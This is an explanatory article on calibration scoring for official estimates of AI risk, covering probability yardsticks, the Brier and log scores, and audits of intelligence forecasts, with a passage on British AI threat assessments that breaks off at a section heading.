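# Calibration scoring and public track records for official estimates of AI risk

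## How a forecast of risk is scored

Calibration scoring measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match what happens. The forecaster assigns probabilities to a large number of future events, and a scorer records which ones occur and compares the results with the forecasts using simple arithmetic. Mandel and Barnes (2014) note in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, an audit of forecasts by Canadian government analysts, that meteorologists and bridge players score very well. They add that intelligence organisations seldom keep such scores, partly because analysts rarely write in numbers and partly because the organisations do not routinely track outcomes. Judgements about the dangers of artificial intelligence raise the same difficulties, and companies as well as governments issue them.

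A government body or AI developer makes an *official estimate* of AI risk when it issues, in its own name, a judgement of a risk's likelihood or size. For example, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. The report's first key judgement is that AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated four catastrophic risks in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It rated sabotage by its own models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

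The words "in its own name" exclude estimates that employees give as their own. Anthropic's prospectus for investors warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), but that warning gives no probability. The same article reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His statement is much closer to something one could score because it includes a number, but it is his estimate and not Anthropic's.

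### Event, date, probability, settlement

A *forecast* is a claim that gives the probability, in numbers or in defined words, that an event will happen by a certain date. An official estimate may not meet this definition. To score a forecast, a scorer also needs a way to *settle* it, which means deciding, by criteria fixed beforehand, whether the event happened.

American intelligence analysts already work under a rule that comes close to this list. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires them to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. The stated reason is that clear meaning allows accuracy to be assessed later. The directive does not require analysts to write down what would count as having been wrong.

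The NCSC's first judgement has a date, January 2026, and a probability, since the centre ties "almost certainly" to a numerical range. But the event is loosely defined, so two honest scorers could reach different verdicts. "Volume" could mean attempted intrusions, successful ones or reports to the authorities, and scorers must also decide whether AI caused the increase. Outsiders cannot score another judgement in the same document, that there is a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states hold enough malware to train an AI model on it, because what those states hold is secret.

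Conditions also make forecasts harder to score. The NCSC assumed that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur within the two years, so a breakthrough would void its judgements without showing them to be wrong. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that if cyber defences lag or stay as they are, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable. A scorer has to establish first whether defences did lag or stay as they were, and can score the rest of the judgement only if they did.

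Anthropic's ratings lack more of what scoring requires. The summary table in its February report has no date and no number, and the event is deliberately broad. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. It also assesses two quantities for each danger: the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices, and the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from everyone else's. No event could settle the second by itself, because it depends on what would have happened without those systems. Anthropic later raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connected with recent cybersecurity incidents. The two labels alone show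 that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Some events can be defined more precisely. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defined a major AI-enabled terror event as one that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from certain laws on advanced AI. A forecast could give such an event a 5% probability by the end of 2027, for example, and name a panel to decide whether it had happened. The panel would still need a rule for what counts as "AI-enabled", such as whether the term covers an attacker who used a chatbot to book a van. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had no clear outcome, typically because the analyst had not defined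 the event precisely enough.

### Probability yardsticks

Most official estimates come in words. A *probability yardstick* is an official table that ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. The British one comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads the development of professional standards for government analysts, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets it out in seven ranges:

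| UK term (PHIA) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American table in Directive 203 also has seven ranges, with two sets of terms that analysts should preferably not mix:

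| US term, first set | US term, second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The same word can therefore mean different things in British and American estimates. "Unlikely" spans ten percentage points in the British table and twenty-five in the American one. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 7% or exactly 50% has no term for it and must round. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20% falls in two of them. The lowest ranges matter most for AI risk. The British term "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million, and the American table has no term for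 anything below 1%.

The UK government expresses likelihood in words because, it says, most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. It also says its chosen terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but there is evidence that readers disagree about what some terms of this kind mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an old survey in the CIA's archives, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents and much disagreement about other terms. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports a quiz in which "realistic possibility" drew the most varied readings of any phrase he tried. The NCSC uses that phrase for some of its hardest judgements about AI, though the ministers who read intelligence assessments may not interpret it as quiz-takers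 do.

The meanings of probability phrases vary even more when no yardstick ties them to numbers. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the most accurate amateur and professional predictors, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He thinks the vagueness protects high-status forecasters, who can at best keep their standing by committing to a number and more often risk losing it.

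Scoring a forecast depends on what the writer meant more than on what the reader understood, and a yardstick settles that only if the writer used it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage applied the Directive 203 scale. Analysts instead used "likely" and "unlikely" in their ordinary senses. The former analyst thinks the scale is too fine, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and proposes four bands in its place. Four bands may well suit forecasts of elections and peace deals, but they would make things worse for catastrophic risks, because 1% and 10% would fall into the same band. A related problem arises with developers' wording. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*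 (2026) uses "somewhat unlikely" to grade some claims, and because neither government's table includes that term, a scorer using either one would have to guess where it belongs.

Both governments separate likelihood from *confidence*, which is how sound the basis for a judgement is. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" comes very close to combining the two. Only likelihood affects the score, so an analyst who says "20%, low confidence" receives the same score as one who says "20%, high confidence".

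Scoring a verbal forecast requires turning it into a number, usually the middle of the word's range. Suppose an American analyst calls an event "unlikely" and it does not happen. Under squared-error scoring, explained below, the penalty at the midpoint of 32.5% is 0.11. If the analyst meant 20%, the right penalty would be 0.04, and if the analyst meant 45%, it would be 0.20. The right penalty can therefore vary by a factor of five within one range, and using the midpoint also erases any distinction the analyst drew between events in that range. A careful scorer computes the result at both ends of each range and publishes the spread. "Could" and "might" are harder to score because no yardstick gives them a range. Mandel and Barnes left such forecasts out of their main analysis, then counted each as 50% as a check.

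### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts f₁ to f_N with outcomes o₁ to o_N it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

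Why square the gap? Because squaring makes honesty the best policy. Let the true chance of an event be p and let the forecaster say f. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − f)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is f². The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the forecaster says. The first term is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% therefore expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 20%, and 0.1825 from reporting either 5% or 35%. Understating the risk to reassure people worsens the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount to alarm them. Because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, statisticians call this a *proper scoring rule*.

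Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p but reports f, the expected score is p + f(1 − 2p), where lower is better. For any p below one half, this is lowest at f = 0. A developer who believed the risk was 20% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting no risk.

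Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so the rule itself gives them no reason to lie. It affects their behaviour only to the extent that they care about the score. A ministry defending its budget or a company selling shares has other interests, as Tetlock's remark on status suggests.

The *log score*, a second proper rule, treats rare events very differently. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If an event given a 1% probability happens, the Brier penalty is 0.99² = 0.98, just under its maximum of 1. The log penalty is −ln(0.01) = 4.6, and the log score has no maximum.

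| Stated probability of an event that then happens | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |

If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a hardly better Brier score than one who gave it 0.01%, but the second forecaster's log score is twice as bad. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected log score by about a quarter. Someone who worries about officials calling a serious danger negligible therefore has reason to prefer the log score.

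Under the logarithmic score, a single event given a 0% chance that then happens brings an infinite penalty and permanently ruins the forecaster's record, though some would consider that fair. The score also works poorly for probabilities expressed in words. If an event described as a "remote chance" on the British yardstick happens, the penalty is 3.0 if the scorer reads the term as 5% and 6.9 if the scorer reads it as 0.1%, so the result depends mainly on the scorer's reading. The Brier score is safer for official estimates that use yardstick terms, though it barely distinguishes between very low probabilities.

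### Three parts of the Brier score

A single Brier score mixes the skill of the forecaster with the difficulty of the questions. Scorers therefore split it. Mandel and Barnes give the standard form:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration

All three terms start from the *base rate*, the share of events in the set that happened. *Variance* is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on what happens, and is largest when half the events happen and close to zero when almost none do. *Discrimination*, also called resolution, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% probability should happen. The calibration term measures the mismatch, so a perfect score is zero.

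In a simple example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to each of five events, one of which happens, and 0.8 to each of five others, three of which happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Whole set | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The base rate is 0.4, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination is the squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, averaged over the ten forecasts. Both groups lie 0.2 from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.04. Calibration is the squared gap between each group's forecast probability and its observed frequency, averaged the same way. The lower group has no gap and the upper group has a gap of 0.2, so the average is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The Brier score is then 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. Calculating the score directly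 from the individual forecasts gives the same result. The squared errors sum to 0.80 for the lower five and 1.40 for the upper five, and 2.20 divided by ten is 0.22.

A forecaster who says 0.4 for all ten events is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of them happened. The calibration and discrimination terms are both zero, and the Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than that of the forecaster who was wrong about the upper group. A minister who received this constant forecast would learn nothing about which of the ten dangers to prepare for. Anyone who knows the base rate can achieve good calibration this way, so an agency that advertises only its calibration tells the public rather little.

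Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor discrimination. If the first forecaster had said 0.6 instead of 0.8 for the upper group, the calibration term would have been zero and the score would have dropped to 0.20. Anyone with the past record can correct future forecasts in the same way, by reading 0.8 as 0.6. Relabelling forecasts like this can't improve discrimination, because it adds no information that would help separate the two groups.

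Two other measures of discrimination appear in the literature. The first divides discrimination by variance, which gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. Here that is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 17%. The second is the area under the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"), which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for no discrimination, 1 for perfect discrimination, and 0.71 for the ten forecasts.

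Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared, because the variance of outcomes depends on the base rate. Someone who always says 1% about events that happen 1% of the time scores 0.0099, which looks much better than 0.22 but shows no skill in distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. A developer that gave tiny probabilities to a long list of catastrophes would likewise get a very good Brier score if none of them happened.

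### Calibration curves, and what counts as overstatement

A *calibration curve* plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the ten-forecast example, the point for 0.2 lies on the diagonal, and the point for 0.8 lies below it because the observed frequency was 0.6.

A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than the forecaster said, and a point above it means they happened more often. If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the forecaster overestimates every probability. If the curve lies above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end, the forecasts are too extreme and the forecaster is *overconfident*. The opposite shape, below at the low end and above at the high end, means the forecaster is *underconfident* and hedges more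 than necessary.

*Overstatement* of risk means that, across many forecasts, the stated probabilities are higher than the frequencies of the harmful events. *Understatement* is the reverse. The simplest measure is the average forecast minus the base rate. In the example, this is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, an overstatement of ten percentage points.

A forecaster who overstates the risk of rare dangers can score as underconfident. Mandel and Barnes use a signed index of confidence. For forecasts below 0.5, they subtract the stated probability from the observed frequency, and for forecasts above 0.5 they do the reverse. A positive average indicates overconfidence. If an agency gives a 20% probability to each of a long series of dangers and 5% of them occur, it has overstated the risk fourfold. Its score is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, which indicates underconfidence because the agency should have been surer that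 each danger would not occur.

A single outcome cannot show that a forecast was too high or too low. Suppose a government gives a 10% chance to an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid within a year. If that figure is correct, an attack will still happen one time in ten, so neither an attack nor its absence would show that the forecast was complacent or alarmist. Even ten independent forecasts of 10% with no event among them are weak evidence of overstatement, since correct forecasts would produce that result about 35% of the time. The rarer the event, the more forecasts are needed. In the worked example, if the true chance of each event in the upper group was 0.8, three or fewer of the five would still happen about a quarter of the time, so the apparent overstatement could easily be bad luck. Whether a 10% chance was worth acting on is a separate question, which also depends on the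 damage and the cost of prevention.

These calculations assume that the events are independent, but the events in official estimates of AI risk often are not. The NCSC's judgements of January 2024 share an assumption about breakthroughs and much the same view of which attackers have the data and skill to use AI well. If that view was mistaken, several of the judgements will be wrong together, and a scorer who counts them as separate tests will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

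## What audits of government intelligence forecasts found

Mandel and Barnes could score Canadian intelligence forecasts only because Barnes had already had his analysts write down numerical probabilities. He directed the analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, and assigned a number to each probability term they used. For example, "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, explained in a 2014 article for Policy Options that the numbers appeared only in internal versions, not in the finished reports that officials read. The numbers helped analysts remember what the terms meant and left a record that could be checked later.

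### Scoring 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes extracted 3,881 judgements from reports that the division produced between March 2005 and December 2011. A quarter of them explained past or current events and 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had a numerical probability. Two subject experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened. Using outsiders mattered because Barnes was auditing his own division. The experts split the forecasts between them, but both coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90% of those. They reached a clear verdict on 1,562 forecasts. The researchers dropped 48 of those because a team had written them or some data were missing, and scored the other 1,514, which came from 15 analysts.

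The analysts did very well. Excluding the few 50-50 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. The area under the ROC curve was 0.940, where 0.5 is no discrimination and 1 is perfect. The variance of the outcomes was 0.240 and the discrimination score was 0.182, so the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes. The calibration index was 0.016. Senior analysts separated events from non-events somewhat better than junior ones, with an area under the curve of 0.951 compared with 0.909.

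The average forecast also came within one percentage point of the base rate. This is weak evidence about whether the analysts exaggerated danger, because the events included good news and negative statements, such as that a certain president would not be elected. An analyst who exaggerated the chances of both war and peace could still have had an average forecast close to the base rate.

### Underconfidence, and a correction for it

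Most of the miscalibration came from underconfidence. On the signed index of confidence, where negative values mean underconfidence, the overall score was −0.076. The median was −0.106 for harder forecasts and −0.044 for easier ones. It was −0.071 for forecasts that mattered more to policy and −0.044 for the rest.

Laboratory studies usually find that people are overconfident on hard questions, so the analysts' underconfidence needs explaining. Mandel and Barnes suggest a professional norm of caution. Analysts have to defend each assessment to managers and sceptical readers, and they hedge most when a mistake would be most serious. However, few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply avoiding a commitment either way. The explanation is plausible, but the audit had no comparison group of analysts who answered the same questions without that pressure.

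Mandel and Barnes corrected for this bias by replacing each forecast f with

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Values of a above 1 push probabilities away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. It reduced mean miscalibration, measured as the square root of the calibration index, from 12.7% to 4.2%. They also tried a cruder version that an office could apply by hand, moving most forecasts one step outwards on the division's own scale (from 75% to 90%, for instance). This reduced miscalibration to 4.6%.

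Both figures probably overstate the improvement, since the researchers tuned the method on the same forecasts they used to measure it. The crude version has a more serious drawback for anyone concerned with disasters, because it turns 10% into 0%. That hardly worsens a Brier score if such events are rare, but an agency using it would tell ministers that a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening cannot happen. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme before studying their own records.

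### Vague forecasts and easy questions

Mandel and Barnes tested whether the good scores depended on which forecasts they had left out. The mean Brier score rose to 0.090 when they put back the numerical forecasts with ambiguous outcomes (about 20%), counting partial non-occurrences as 0.25, unknown cases as 0.5 and partial occurrences as 0.75. The score was 0.097 when they put back the "could" and "might" forecasts, about 16% of all the plain ones, and treated each as a 50% forecast.

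The first check is rather lenient, since a forecast scored against an outcome of 0.5 can't score worse than 0.25. A harsher assumption is that the ambiguous forecasts averaged 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The overall score would then have been about 0.11, still less than half of 0.25, so excluding the ambiguous forecasts doesn't explain the result.

The difficulty of the questions is a more troublesome issue. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary that accompanied the audit, point out that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Experts rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but they did so after the events. Tetlock and Mellers ask what these forecasts were harder than, and doubt that anyone can rate difficulty reliably in hindsight.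 If the question is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date, and they do not, a rater may call it easy even if one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained the earlier result in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They took 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and were able to code 2,013, translating verbal probabilities into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. The authoritative "key judgements" were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts of 5% or lower and 95% or higher, where one would expect to find the easy questions, discriminated less well than the less certain ones. This is good evidence that easy questions did not produce the result. The study does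 not show how well the same analysts would forecast over five years.

The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, could not be coded, largely because of imprecise language. Even if all of them were treated as 50% probabilities, the whole set would still have beaten various guessing strategies by a wide margin. But nearly half of the forecasts officials received could never be proved wrong. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of about a decade of this Canadian research, adds that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability terms. The good scores are based on the probabilities analysts intended, so the forecasts may have been less accurate as officials understood them.

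### Tetlock's political experts

The Canadian results surprised people partly because of Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By Mandel and Barnes's account, Tetlock's experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes and were clearly less accurate than statistical models. The experts were overconfident, and experience made no difference to their accuracy.

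Tetlock and Mellers attribute much of the contrast to working conditions. The earlier experts did worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead, and when they had strong theoretical commitments and did not feel accountable for their answers. The Canadian analysts made short-range forecasts that their managers reviewed. Tetlock and Mellers also report that their best teams had similar Brier scores in a later tournament, which was sponsored by an American intelligence research agency and used time frames like the Canadian ones. This suggests that time frame and accountability explain much of the gap, although the questions differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. In Policy Options, Mandel rejects both the claim that intelligence analysts had won an unambiguous victory and attempts to explain their success away.

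*Long range subjective probability* analyses expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead at things that change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. As the horizon lengthened, accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage.

### American reports against a prediction market

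An American study found much less favorable results. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014 with the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market. Analysts on a classified network used points to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions, and the price served as the group's probability.

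The researchers drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. Most of the questions were much more precise than the original text. In the paper's fictional example, a warning of widespread internal violence becomes a question about whether, before a given date, fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 of their members within a week, including at least ten on each side. Because the reports gave forecasts in words, five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probability that each report implied. These analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading each report.

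The market was more accurate than the reports, with a mean absolute error of 0.302 against 0.416. It also had newer information, because its questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner doubt that this explains the market's lead, because the lead was largest when the delay was short (0.170 for delays of up to 35 days) and almost disappeared when it was long (0.017 for delays of more than 50 days).

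Neither method was well calibrated:

| Range of forecasts | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| around 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| around 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| around 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| around 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Taking the middle of each range, the average forecast was roughly 43% for the reports and 35% for the market, so both heavily overstated how likely the events were. The calibration index was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, while the Canadian analysts had scored 0.016. Stastny and Lehner say there is no obvious explanation, though the questions seemed unusually challenging to them. Their wording of the questions may have contributed. A general warning of violence can come true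 in many ways, and a question about 100 deaths in one week covers only some of them, so a reader who applied the report's probability to the narrower event would have guessed too high.

Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the probabilities the five readers attributed to the reports largely reflected the readers' own views. The attributed probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with the readers' own forecasts, and readers who were better forecasters also made the reports look more accurate. Mandel also calculated Brier scores, on which lower is better. The market scored 0.188 and the readers' own initial forecasts scored practically the same, at 0.194, while the attributed probabilities scored 0.252.

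Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, reply that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. Someone who predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's predictions will produce two similar lists, because summer is hotter than winter. They therefore compared the probabilities each reader attributed to the reports with the other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced that reader. The average correlation between attributed probabilities and personal forecasts was 0.43 when both came from the same reader and 0.26 when they came from different readers. Lehner and Stastny estimate that the readers' own opinions explain about 12% of the variance in the attributed probabilities. They add that they set out to score the reports as readers understood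 them, regardless of what the reports' writers meant.

The reply answers the charge of contamination fairly well, but it doesn't address Mandel's finding that individual readers, working alone, matched the market. That finding makes it hard to attribute the market's lead to the wisdom of crowds. The study also can't measure the skill of the analysts who wrote the reports, because its scores depend so heavily on who read the text that they are mainly evidence about the text. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

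However, inferring probabilities from text does not always produce bad scores. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, applied a similar method to eight commercial forecasts and the declassified key judgements of two American National Intelligence Estimates. Of the 34 events that readers judged about 80% likely, 28 happened. Across all 144 events, the products were reasonably calibrated but slightly overconfident.

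### What officials believe before anyone reviews it

All the studies above scored written products or analysts' forecasts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) instead surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, collecting 63,130 judgements. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future.

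Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110% on average. Asking officials only how likely an AI disaster is, and not how likely it is that none will occur, may produce similarly inflated estimates.

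These results differ sharply from Canada's, but they come from quick survey answers rather than finished assessments. Review by managers may turn overconfident hunches into cautious reports, as Mandel and Barnes's explanation implies. Friedman thinks it is not obvious whether institutions reduce or amplify overconfidence, and no study has followed the same judgements from hunch to published report. He also found that officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did better, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for those who did not.

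### Why most agencies keep no score

Mandel and Irwin write that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so they do not know how accurate they are or in which direction they tend to err. Mandel and Barnes say that, besides lacking numerical forecasts and recorded outcomes, agencies have only recently received clear guidance from researchers on scoring, and that some staff may be nervous about what the scores would show.

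When Lehner and colleagues raised the idea of scoring forecasts with American analysts, some replied that it was impossible and others that it was undesirable. The first group argued, among other things, that policymakers may act on a forecast and prevent the event, a problem that needs separate treatment. The second group argued that an early warning is useful because it comes before anyone can be confident. Lehner and colleagues answer that early warnings can still be scored, because analysts who give them low probabilities are well calibrated when most of the events never happen.

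Agency reviews that draw lessons from individual cases, which some analysts would prefer, are unreliable because people misremember their forecasts. Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts remembered their forecasts as 10% to 15% closer to what happened than they had been. Vague wording adds to the problem, because an analyst who wrote "may occur" can honestly remember having meant "probably" or "probably not".

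In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why American agencies had not built prediction markets or polls into their reporting. They attributed this to bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, and poor knowledge of the platforms.

Tetlock and Mellers note that the Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, while the public usually blames an agency more for missing a big event. An analyst with the best record in the world would get no praise if their only mistake was missing World War III. After a scandal, agencies tend to become quicker or slower to raise an alarm to avoid repeating the last mistake. This trades one kind of error for the other without improving their ability to tell real threats from false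 ones.

### How far the results apply to AI

The Canadian audits show that government analysts can make well-calibrated forecasts on serious subjects, and that an agency can check those forecasts with two outside coders and a spreadsheet. They also show how damaging vague wording is. These lessons should apply to AI estimates too, because they are more about how forecasts are written and checked than about what is being forecast.

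The accuracy itself is much less likely to carry over to forecasts about AI. The Canadian analysts answered many similar questions about a region they knew well, and nearly always looked less than a year ahead. The British cyber centre's first AI assessment looked two years ahead, at a technology with hardly any history to extrapolate from. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, says analysts do quite well at projecting the present forward in a straight line, and contrasts this with forecasting a break from the norm or a wholly new development.

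The Canadian scale also had no step between 0% and 10%. The 2014 audit therefore cannot show whether analysts can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, which is the kind of distinction that official estimates of AI catastrophe often require. No intelligence audit offers a set of forecasts with known outcomes that is comparable to Anthropic's description of a risk as "very low but not negligible".

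AI developers also differ from intelligence analysts because they can act on their own forecasts. Mandel and Barnes expected analysts to be good forecasters partly because forecasts are their main product and they do not act on them. They contrasted analysts with physicians, who may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts if the patient recovers. A developer that rates the danger of its own model and then adds safeguards is more like the physician. If nothing goes wrong, the developer may credit the safeguards and never ask whether its rating was accurate.

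The audits also do not provide a standard correction. The probabilities in the Canadian reports were not extreme enough, while most of those in the American reports were too high. This research therefore does not support discounting every official warning about AI by half, or doubling every reassurance. The closest parallel to AI is probably nuclear proliferation, where analysts also had to judge the spread of a dangerous technology. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and became more accurate over time.

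## Government assessments of AI threats checked against events

Official forecasts about AI do not appear to have had an audit like the Canadian one, but three British documents contain enough dates and words from the probability yardstick for a small trial. The UK Government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* appeared in October 2023, just before the Bletchley AI Safety Summit, and covers crime, terrorism, politics and accidents but not military uses. The NCSC published its first assessment of AI and cyber attacks in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

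The scores here are a worked example. Another scorer could reasonably settle several of the judgements differently, so each disputed judgement also has a score under the other reading. One weakness, which the Canadian audits avoided, is that the sample consists of a few judgements chosen by hand with the outcomes already known. The 2023 document uses the official yardstick's terms without printing the table, so scoring it assumes that the terms refer to the same ranges.

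Some deadlines are ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean before 1 January 2025 or before the end of that year, and one passage in the 2023 document uses "the next 18 months", which implies April 2025. The NCSC's first assessment uses "the next two years", "the next eighteen months", "to 2025" and "before 2025", of which only the last is unambiguous. "To 2027", in the later assessment, could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

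### How far AI automated hacking

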